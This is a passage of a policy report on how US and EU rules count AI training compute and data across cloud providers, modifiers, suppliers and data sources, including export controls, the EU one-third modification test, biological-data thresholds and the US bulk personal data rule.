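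Identity checks also affect far more companies than training reports do. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its January proposal could apply to between 25 and 1,837 providers. The higher figure includes every American telecommunications reseller, most of which probably don't resell cloud computing. Each provider would have to collect names, payment details and internet addresses from foreign customers, including those who only want to run a website, so most of this information would have nothing to do with training large models. Some commenters on an earlier version of the checks also doubted that they would stop skilled attackers, who know how to avoid identification.

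### A common standard for compute accounts

Even an honest developer can have trouble combining records from several clouds. Suppose one provider bills for 21 million chip-hours and another for about 2.6 million server-hours. If each server contains eight chips, each bill covers about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming both providers use H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. Someone who mistook the server-hours for chip-hours would put the second provider's share at 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

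The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, argues for a common standard for counting compute, just as shared accounting rules let a company combine its accounts from several banks. Cloud providers offer tools for tracking usage, but the industry has no agreed format, and sometimes even the divisions of one large company don't share one. Many of the available programs estimate compute instead of measuring it, or work only with one vendor's products. CSET wants standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to develop a shared method with companies that already have internal systems.

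A useful standard for the reporting laws would cover the inputs to the machine formula and identify the training run, so that the developer can separate it from experiments and from answering users. This would make the developer's total more accurate and easier to audit. But one cloud provider still wouldn't learn from it what another had sold, because each would send its statement only to its own customer.

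### Shared customer identifiers

To find training runs split across providers without relying on the developer, a regulator would have to combine the providers' records. Each provider could report its large customers' chip-hours under a common identifier, such as the 20-character codes that already identify companies in financial markets. The regulator would then add up the chip-hours for each code. Affiliates have their own codes, so the regulator would also need to know who owns whom.

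The providers would have to start reporting well below 10^26 operations. If there are n providers and each reports only customers above some level r, a customer can rent almost n × r without appearing in any report. With 25 providers, the lower of the bureau's two estimates, r would have to be 4 × 10^24 operations to keep the hidden total below 10^26. That much computing costs about $2.8 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Plenty of ordinary businesses might spend that much, and many of them would only be running finished models for their users.

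A customer's chip-hours also reveal commercial secrets. A sudden increase may show that a start-up has begun training its next model, and the total gives a good idea of its budget. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and develop their own models, so if cloud providers exchanged these figures directly, some would learn their competitors' plans. They would also learn how much business their rivals had won, which could raise problems under competition law.

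Cryptographic methods can reduce this exposure. In a simple version, pairs of providers agree on random numbers, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Suppose three providers supplied a customer with 3, 3 and 5 units of 10^25 operations each. The first two agree on the number 40, and the second and third on 25. The first provider sends the regulator 3 + 40 = 43, the second sends 3 − 40 + 25 = −12, and the third sends 5 − 25 = −20. When the regulator adds these figures, the random numbers cancel out, so it gets the correct total of 11 units, or 1.1 × 10^26 operations, without learning what any single provider sold.

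The calculation is easier than getting the providers to agree which records concern the same customer and getting every relevant provider to take part. The total would omit compute from any foreign cloud that stays out and from the customer's own cluster. Strict rules for American providers could also send customers abroad, as some commenters warned about the special measures in the January proposal. Requiring a declaration of the planned total seems a better first step, because it exposes much less information and includes the customer's own machines. Pooled records would be more useful for checking declarations that the regulator already has reason to doubt.

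### The export rule of November 2026 and the pending bill

The United States now has a rule that can count several data centres together, although it requires a licence rather than a report on a training run. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

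The rule concerns companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre gives such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), that capacity can be at one data centre or spread across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads.

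Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 has a value of about 15,800 at both 16-bit precision (989 × 16) and 8-bit precision (1,979 × 8), so the measure avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 cluster test. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which would need more than a year to perform even 10^25 operations at 40 per cent utilisation.

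If two linked data centres each offer 500 H100s to the same Chinese company, the combined figure is 15.8 million and the rule applies, even though each centre is below the limit. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns companies not to assess connected facilities in isolation. If the centres belong to rival clouds and have no connection, each is counted separately, at 7.9 million. The customer might link them by running one training job across both, but neither owner could tell that the limit applied without learning about the other's part.

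The rule therefore still depends on what suppliers know. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, as in the January 2024 proposal. Suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted companies, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also applies when someone else uses the capacity to train a model for a restricted company, so the company can't avoid it by hiring a contractor. It doesn't require a figure for the total compute behind a model, and it doesn't cover an American or European developer that rents from several clouds.

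The bureau's authority over rented computing is less certain than its authority over chip exports. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the bureau previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over rented computing, apparently on the premise that it needed new legislation.

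That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would add remote access to the activities that the bureau can license and penalise. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. It had not passed the Senate by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, and it will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill would give the November rule a firmer legal basis, but a duty to add up one developer's training across several clouds would need a separate rule.

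## Do any rules leave small contributions out?

No compute reporting law appears to let a developer leave out a supplier's share because it is small. An EU provider has to add its contractor's compute whether that is 19 per cent of the total or 0.001 per cent. The definitions in California, New York and Illinois set no minimum size for a contribution either.

Some existing rules are easy to mistake for an exemption for small contributions. The EU leaves out diagnostic tests and the training of distillation teachers because of the type of work, however much compute they use. The American revenue tests spare small companies some duties but don't change what counts toward a model's total. The EU's minimum for companies that modify someone else's model determines which of them become providers.

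The AI Office's 2025 draft came closest to an EU exemption, with a sentence that presumed an approximation valid if it changed the result by less than 5 per cent. For the invented company's total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, this might have excused omissions of up to 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a quarter of the contractor's share. The 5 per cent applied to the final result, so a developer with ten suppliers at 1 per cent each could not have left out all ten. The final guidelines instead have the 30 per cent margin of error, which is for figures a provider can't determine precisely and gives it no obvious reason to leave out a figure it knows.

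### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified version. The European Commission considers the company a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator it uses for such a change is whether the modification took more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

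If the number of parameters stays the same, the design formula turns the one-third threshold into a comparison of training tokens. To become a provider, another company would have to train Llama 3.3 70B on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of Meta's 15 trillion. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of that model may have used about 8 billion, roughly a six-hundredth of that amount. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the law firm Slaughter and May (2025) considers the threshold quite high.

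A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

These fixed figures are usually stricter than the normal test because they are a third of the lowest total that would ordinarily put the original model in its class. For a 70-billion-parameter model without systemic risk, the fixed figure allows only about 79 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion when the modifier knows how Llama was trained. A company planning a large modification therefore has good reason to look for the original developer's figures.

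A new provider's duties depend on whether the original model has systemic risk. If it doesn't, and the modification doesn't create any, the new provider's documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content have to cover only the modification. If the original does have systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models.

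A developer's own later training counts towards the model's total however small it is, and the one-third rule doesn't exempt it. In the draft, a large enough modification by the original developer could create a separate model, but Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the final test applies only to downstream companies.

### Why the test is relative

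The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a given amount of text takes 70 times as many operations for a model with 70 billion parameters as for a model with one billion. Under a fixed threshold, a company modifying a large model would therefore become a provider after training on much less text than a company modifying a small one.

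The draft set a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models, so a company modifying a larger model would reach it with less data: about 7 billion tokens on a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 500 billion on a one-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Llama, at about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, would have been close to that threshold. The Commission also wanted to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. The relative threshold is lower for those models, but modifying them also takes less compute.

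This is a good reason for treating large and small models alike, but it doesn't show that a modification using less than a third of the original model's compute is unimportant. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP, another company could train it with a further 3 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below the one-third threshold. A company training a model from scratch has to notify the Commission at 10^25 FLOP, a third of what the modifier used. The draft would have made the modifier a provider at roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, because it used a fixed figure for models with systemic risk.

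DeepSeek's R1 suggests that training below the one-third threshold can greatly change what a model can do. The later training that made it a reasoning model took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 25 per cent of the compute for its base model. If an independent company had done this training, it would have stayed below the threshold. The Commission could still treat that company as a provider, since the fraction is only an indicator of a significant change.

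### Three modifications in a row

Small modifications can add up when several companies work on the same model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes it. Three unrelated companies then modify it one after another, each using compute equal to 30 per cent of the total so far.

| Company | Compute added (FLOP) | New total (FLOP) | Addition as a share of the model it received | Addition as a share of the first model |
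|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 5.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | – | – |
| Modifier A | 1.5 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% |
| Modifier B | 1.95 × 10^24 | 8.45 × 10^24 | 30% | 39% |
| Modifier C | 2.54 × 10^24 | 1.10 × 10^25 | 30% | 51% |

The final model has 2.2 times the compute of the first (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3) and is above the EU threshold. If each company compares the compute it added with that of the model it received, none of them becomes a provider. If each added exactly a third, eight companies could multiply the original compute almost tenfold.

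This assumes that "the original model" means the model each modifier received, which seems the most natural reading. But the guidelines don't cover chains of modifications. Modifier A has not become the provider of a new model, so the Commission could argue that the first developer's model is still the original. B and C would then both be over the one-third threshold.

The Commission's reason for a relative test fits this second reading better. The number of parameters hasn't changed, so training on a given amount of text takes C no more compute than it took A. It is hard to see why C should be allowed more compute just because A and B have already modified the model. Even on this reading, though, three companies could each add 30 per cent of the original compute, bringing the total to 1.9 times the original, without any of them becoming a provider.

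This only works if the companies are independent of the first developer. Few companies are currently likely to use so much compute to modify someone else's model. The Commission also expects few modifications to exceed a third, and chose the rule mainly with the future in mind.

### A small modification that crosses 10^25

A single modification can push total compute over the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP if the original model is already close to it. For example, if a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company modifies it with another 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, although the modification used only 22 per cent as much compute as the original training.

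The original developer doesn't seem to have to notify anyone. Its total is still 9 × 10^24, because an unrelated company's work doesn't count towards it.

The modifier's position is less clear. The compute behind reused parameters counts, so its version has a total of 1.1 × 10^25 and the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. But only the provider has to notify the Commission, and a company that adds 22 per cent doesn't normally become one. So under the guidelines, it seems that nobody has to report the model, even though it is above the threshold. If one company had done all the work, it would have had to notify the Commission.

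The AI Office's draft had covered this case. A modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original compute plus its own exceeded 10^25, provided it knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office reasoned that the original developer, being below the threshold, would not have assessed the model for systemic risk. The modifier would therefore have been the first company with a duty to do so.

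The final guidelines omit this condition, and the Commission doesn't explain why. Their section on modifiers and systemic risk covers only original models already classified as having systemic risk. The Commission may have thought its rule on reused parameters was enough, but that rule only determines the model's total, not who its provider is.

Two arguments still support requiring the modifier to notify. Taking a model over 10^25 could itself be a significant change in systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying test. The Act's definition of a provider could also include the modifier, and a court could adopt that reading because the guidelines don't bind it. A cautious company in this position would probably ask the AI Office whether it must notify, or send a notice anyway.

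For a single modifier, the gap is fairly narrow. An addition of a third or less can take a model over 10^25 FLOP only if the original took more than 7.5 × 10^24, and the new total can't exceed about 1.33 × 10^25. Private synthetic data could widen the gap, because the narrow count for models without systemic risk leaves out the compute used to generate it. If a modifier used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that originally took 9 × 10^24, and another 2 × 10^24 to generate the training text, the cumulative total would be 1.3 × 10^25, but the modifier's share under the one-third test would probably still be 22 per cent.

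### An export exception that added up small shipments

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide licence requirement for exports of advanced chips, but one of its exceptions let a recipient buy a limited number each year without a licence. This exception applied to chip exports, whereas the reporting laws apply to the training of models.

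The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) limited each recipient to 26.9 million units of total processing performance per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The exception wasn't available to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau thought such amounts posed no significant national security risk because they were well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,700 H100s would take nearly six months to perform 10^25 operations and almost five years to perform 10^26.

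Shipments from different exporters counted toward the same limit, even if they went through several intermediaries. If three exporters each sold a company 600 H100s in the same year, the total would be about 28.5 million units, and the third shipment would need a licence even though each shipment was about a third of the limit. The regulation also defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company, so a group couldn't get a separate allowance for each subsidiary.

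The bureau made the recipient add up its purchases, since only the recipient knew about all of them. Before each shipment, the exporter had to obtain a certificate that the recipient had not reached its limit, and then send a copy to the bureau within 30 days. Exporters also had to notify the bureau before shipping 3.2 million units or more, about 200 H100s, and the recipient had to notify the bureau when it reached the limit. Exporters did not need to see each other's sales records, but the bureau could compare the certificates and notices it received.

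The annual allowance exempted recipients whose total was small, but even an order for ten chips used up part of it. One weakness was that the allowance reset each year, so a company could buy 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 in January.

There is no evidence of how well the certificates would have worked. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the bureau's statement that the old rule "has never been enforced". The November 2026 rule on remote access formally rescinded the old rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says this also removed the low-volume exception.

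The new rule's minimum of 12 million units doesn't replace the old exception, because the minimum is based on access to computing capacity, while the exception was based on a recipient's yearly purchases. National Law Review notes that access through an intermediary also counts towards the minimum.

The Commerce Department also considered a simpler procedure for small orders. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft, since withdrawn, that would have offered faster approval for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Exporters would still have needed approval for these shipments.

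### A draft treaty with very low limits

Some proposals for stricter controls also exempt small projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Training below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval or monitoring. Between 10^22 and 10^24 it would need both, and above 10^24 it would be illegal.

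The limits on chips are also low. Nobody could keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s in one place outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Governments in the coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones, and inspectors would check how the monitored facilities used their chips.

At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days, so a small laboratory could run modest experiments unsupervised. The same cluster would need five years to reach 10^24, so using it alone to break the ban would be very slow.

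Like the export exception, these limits concern whole projects and clusters. They include no instruction to subtract a supplier's share from the total for a larger training run. Fifty owners with 16 H100s each could together perform 10^25 operations in a year if they managed to train one model efficiently over the connections between them. They would need approval for any joint run above 10^22 operations, but inspectors might not know about the run because no single cluster would be large enough to require monitoring.

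Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they consider a threshold that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so their treaty would ban training even that model. A reporting law has a more modest aim than a ban, so the burden of monitoring work at 10^22 FLOP would be hard to justify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet the political will for their agreement.

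### Would an exemption be worth having?

The main argument for an exemption is that it would save work. A developer may buy training text from dozens of vendors, some of which used a model to write only a few thousand examples. Asking each vendor for its figures makes work for both sides, and the answers may not change even the second significant figure of the total. Small vendors may also have kept no records.

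Developers cannot know the size of some contributions, for example when several closed models generated a dataset. This is a weaker reason for exempting small contributions than it seems, because a developer could claim the exemption only if it knew that the missing contribution was below the limit for it. If it knows that, it can add the limit to its total as a cautious estimate.

Invoices can often provide that bound. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a developer that paid its smallest vendors a total of $70,000 could enter 10^23 FLOP, or 1 per cent of the EU threshold, for the whole group without questioning each vendor. But this doesn't work if a vendor sold the same generated text to many customers, because each customer would have paid only part of the cost of generating it.

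Many small contributions can make a large total, which is the argument against exempting them. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training and gets 5 × 10^23 from each of 12 suppliers. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, but each supplier provides only about 4 per cent. A rule that ignored shares below 5 per cent would exclude all 12 suppliers and halve the counted total. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would help, but a developer could still exclude the same amount by splitting it equally among a little over 50 suppliers.

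A percentage limit is also awkward to apply, because the developer has to know the total before it can tell which shares are small enough to leave out. A fixed limit avoids this problem. The EU could, for example, let developers ignore contributions below 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of its threshold.

Any such rule should also limit the total left out. If that limit were 10^23 FLOP, or 1 per cent of the threshold, a developer could ignore up to ten contributions of nearly 10^22 each, but would have to start counting once the omissions could exceed the limit. The possible error would be far smaller than the 30 per cent the Commission already accepts. Developers would save some paperwork, although they would still need a rough idea of what all their small suppliers had contributed.

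## How do thresholds on data work, and are amounts from several sources added?

No reporting law now in force has a separate threshold for the amount of training data. A compute threshold accounts for it indirectly because, as the European Commission notes, compute reflects both model size and the amount of data.

A fixed limit on tokens would be the same for models of every size, but smaller models need more tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By the design formula, a model with 400 billion parameters reaches it after training on about 4 trillion tokens, one with 70 billion after 24 trillion, and one with 7 billion after 240 trillion.

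But a compute total doesn't show what the data contains, where it came from or whom it describes. A few rules and proposals address these questions, and each adds up data differently.

### Biological sequence data

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations, instead of the general 10^26, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Biological sequences are strings of letters that stand for the chemical units of DNA, RNA or proteins. Models trained on them are much smaller than general language models, so none of them would have reached the higher threshold.

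Several biological models have passed the lower threshold. Training xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the design formula. ESM3's developers put the largest version of their protein model at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the largest version of Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion tokens took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

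All three clearly count as biological models. Whether a model trained on a mixture counts depends on the meaning of "primarily", which the order didn't define. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on DNA and ordinary text, and "primarily" means more than half of the tokens.

| Training data | Total compute (FLOP) | DNA share of tokens | Threshold that applies | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
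| 2 trillion DNA tokens, 1.5 trillion text tokens | 4.2 × 10^23 | 57% | 10^23 | Yes |
| The same, plus another trillion text tokens | 5.4 × 10^23 | 44% | 10^26 | No |

The second version was trained on the same DNA and used more compute, but the extra text puts it in the class with the higher threshold.

The DNA share also depends on the unit. If each DNA letter is one token, as in Evo 2, the first version has 2 trillion letters of DNA. At four characters per token, its text has about 6 trillion characters, so DNA makes up only 25 per cent of the characters. If the developer instead treats every six DNA letters as one token, DNA makes up about 18 per cent of the tokens.

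When a model is trained in stages, the share of its data that is DNA depends on whether the earlier stages count. A company might download a text model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and continue training it on a trillion tokens of DNA. The company's own training takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP and uses only DNA, but DNA makes up just 6 per cent of the model's total training data. This resembles the dispute in California over whether the original model's compute counts towards a fine-tuner's total.

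Regulators could avoid most of these problems by counting only the compute used on biological sequences. That figure is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP for both versions in the table, so adding text would make no difference. But this test would also cover some general models. If 0.3 per cent of the 15 trillion tokens behind a 400-billion-parameter model were biological sequences, training on them would take about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

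No regulator settled what "primarily" means before President Trump revoked the order. The word still matters because the Treasury's rule on investments in Chinese AI companies also uses it.

### Biosecurity data levels

The order's lower threshold treated all biological sequences alike, whether they came from wheat or a dangerous virus. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controls on the data itself, based on what a model could learn from it.

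They point out that Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The model then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. Some of the same researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from such viruses. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity.

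Fine-tuning of this kind can take very little compute. Training a 40-billion-parameter model on a billion letters of viral sequence would take 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/400 of the order's biological threshold. The step that restored the missing ability would therefore add very little to a compute count, but a control on the viral data could prevent it.

The proposal has five biosecurity data levels (BDLs):

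| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which covers most biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive outside a host or evade tests | Accredited users |
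| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance, in a secure research environment |

In a secure research environment, approved researchers run their code where the data is held and can take out only results that have been checked. For the most hazardous data, this could mean that a developer can train a model there but can't take out its parameters.

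The levels have no numerical thresholds yet. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would specify the virus families, types of data and quantities for each level. The scientist leading a study would classify the data before collecting it, and a committee would review the decision. The first duty would therefore fall on the data's producer, who may have no connection with any model developer.

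A download limit is a kind of quantity threshold, since it caps how much one user can take from a provider in a given time. A user could still take the permitted amount from each of several providers. From BDL-2 upwards, the proposal includes monitoring across institutions, which might detect this. It doesn't include a rule for adding up one user's downloads from different providers.

The framework would apply only to newly created data, so anyone could still train on the viral sequences already in public databases. It also assumes that measurements of what a virus does, such as how tightly it binds to human cells, are more dangerous to train on than its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need to be revised if this approach works well enough. Their evidence that removing data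 weakens a model is stronger than their evidence for where to draw the lines between levels.

The case for controlling data is stronger for biological AI than for general language models. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will keep depending on large datasets, and laboratory measurements are expensive to reproduce. A blog post, *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), compares the data proposal with a January 2026 report from NTI|bio, a biosecurity group, which proposes restricting access to finished tools according to their risk. The two approaches could work together, since controls on tools would also cover models trained on data that is already public.

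### Dataset size as a reason to designate a model

In the EU, the amount of data can also matter for a model below the compute threshold. The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act when it designates a model as having systemic risk. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* lists dataset size, the number of parameters, training compute and the types of input and output among these criteria.

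The annex refers to the "quality or size of the data set", for example in tokens, but sets no threshold for it. It does set one for a model's reach, and presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users have access.

The criterion could matter most for a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text. A model with 5 billion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a third of the EU threshold, but it is trained on about seven times as much text as the invented company's model. The Commission could count the amount of text in favour of designation. Because the annex also mentions quality, the Commission could also give weight to a much smaller dataset of expert reasoning.

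The annex doesn't explain how to combine data from several vendors. Since the criterion is about the model's dataset, it is most naturally read as counting all the data, whoever supplied it. How to count repeated text is less clear. If a developer trains four times on the same trillion tokens, the design formula gives 4 trillion, but the dataset contains only 1 trillion.

### The EU's training-data summary

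Every provider of a general-purpose model, open-source or not, must publish a summary of the model's training content, mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's form and includes several thresholds. These determine how much detail a provider must give about each source, not whether it must publish a summary.

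To report the overall amount of data, the provider adds all its sources together and chooses a range for each modality (type of content). Text has three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The invented company used 14 trillion tokens in total, so it chooses the highest range. Such wide ranges protect trade secrets but are of little use to outsiders trying to estimate a model's training compute.

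The other cut-offs apply to particular sources:

| Source | Cut-off | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | More than 3% of all public data used in any one modality | Name and link for each dataset above the cut-off; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | None | Whether it has such licences, and for which modalities |
| Other private datasets | None | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
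| Scraped websites | Top 10% of domain names by amount of content; for small and medium-sized firms, the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower | The list of names and a description of the content |
| Synthetic data made by or for the provider | None | The models that generated it |

Suppose 4 trillion of the invented company's tokens came from public datasets. The 3 per cent cut-off is then 120 billion tokens, so a dataset of 200 billion is "large" and the company has to name it. If the company split the dataset into two halves of 100 billion, each would be below the cut-off, but the template says providers must measure a dataset "without splitting" it. Filtering part of a collection doesn't create a new dataset either.

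This rule covers only collections published as a single package. If a company uses 34 separate public datasets of equal size, each makes up about 2.9 per cent of the total and the company doesn't have to name any of them. It still has to describe their content in general terms. A group of related datasets from one publisher could also go unnamed, because the template doesn't add up datasets by publisher.

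A relative cut-off also moves when the total changes. If the company adds another 3 trillion tokens from other public datasets, the cut-off rises to 210 billion and the 200-billion-token dataset no longer needs to be named. Extra text has the same effect on the "primarily" test for biological models. Developers count a dataset's size after filtering, so one that keeps a tenth of a huge dataset counts only that tenth.

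In January 2025 the AI Office (2025) presented a draft that also set a threshold for private data. Providers would have listed private datasets acquired from third parties if they exceeded 5 per cent of the data in that category. In the final version, providers can leave a private dataset of any size unnamed if its use isn't publicly known.

### Counting scraped websites

A large company that scraped 2 million domains has to list 200,000 of them. A small or medium-sized company has to list either 5 per cent of its domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. If it also scraped 2 million, 5 per cent would be 100,000, so it has to list only 1,000. The 5 per cent figure is lower only if the company scraped fewer than 20,000 domains. The European Commission confirms these figures in its answers to common questions.

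It is less clear how to rank the domains. Soon after publication, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported uncertainty about whether the 10 per cent applies to each modality or to all of them together, and about how to measure the content's size. The AI Office's draft called for a list per modality. The final text calls for a list "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". This seems to exclude a ranking dominated by one type of content, but the text doesn't provide a method.

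The choice could completely change which sources are listed. The text of 100,000 newspaper articles, at 5 kilobytes each, takes up half a gigabyte, about as much as an hour of compressed video. If a developer ranked all its sources by file size, video sites could fill the list and many newspapers would be left off, although newspaper publishers are among those the summary is meant to help.

The template counts data by domain name. Material from all parts of example.com is added together, but material from example.fr is counted separately. The template has no rule for adding domains with the same owner, so a publisher with 50 local newspapers on 50 domains could supply a great deal of text without any of its sites reaching the top 10 per cent.

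The provider has to include websites that contractors scraped "on behalf of" it. But if it uses a ready-made public collection of web pages, such as Common Crawl, it reports the collection as a public dataset and doesn't have to list the domains inside it.

The template requires more for synthetic data than the compute rules do. The EU's compute count leaves out the training of a distillation teacher, but a company has to name the teacher in its summary if the teacher is a general-purpose model on the market, however few examples it generated. The invented company would have to name the 400-billion-parameter model that its contractor used. If the teacher isn't on the market, the company has to provide information about it, partly so that nobody can hide a source by passing it through another model.

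### The US rule on bulk personal data

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) has more explicit instructions for adding up data than any of the AI reporting rules. The rule, which took effect in April 2025, restricts deals that give China and other "countries of concern", or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. It prohibits selling them such data but allows certain other arrangements, such as hiring one of them as a vendor, if the American company takes security measures.

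The rule applies once the data covers more than a certain number of people or devices:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data about the human body, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and facial images | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Finances | 10,000 people |
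| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

Data counts toward a threshold even if it is encrypted or has had names removed. There is no minimum for data about certain government sites or data marketed as being about government staff.

The data thresholds, like the compute thresholds, are round numbers. They differ by factors of ten because the Department of Justice thought the evidence couldn't support anything more precise. It asked for comments twice and followed up with commenters who had suggested other numbers, but received no data that would justify one figure over another.

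If a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest threshold among them appears to apply to the whole. A file with fingerprints of 500 people and health records of 5,000 would be below the threshold for each type, but as combined data it would exceed the applicable threshold of 1,000. Mixing data types therefore makes this rule stricter, whereas adding text to a biological model's training data could have taken the model out of the executive order's stricter class.

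### Twelve months, one seller and one buyer

A company has to add up all transactions over the preceding 12 months between the same American party and the same foreign one, so it can't avoid the rule by dividing a sale into small deliveries. A commenter gave the example of a financial company that makes two transactions a month, each with data about 450 people. After 22 transactions the total is 9,900, and the 23rd takes it to 10,350, above the threshold of 10,000. This assumes that each transaction concerns different people, since the threshold is a number of people, not records.

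The window moves forward continuously, so a company can't stay under the threshold by selling data about 9,000 people in December and another 9,000 in January. A chip buyer could have split purchases this way under the annual allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule doesn't add together transactions by different sellers. The department confirmed that each legal entity has its own count, even if it is the parent or subsidiary of another. If a Chinese company bought 90 genomes from each of three American laboratories, it would have 270, but none of the laboratories would have passed the threshold of 100. However, the rule prohibits evasion, so a group that divided one sale among its subsidiaries to stay below the threshold would still risk a penalty.

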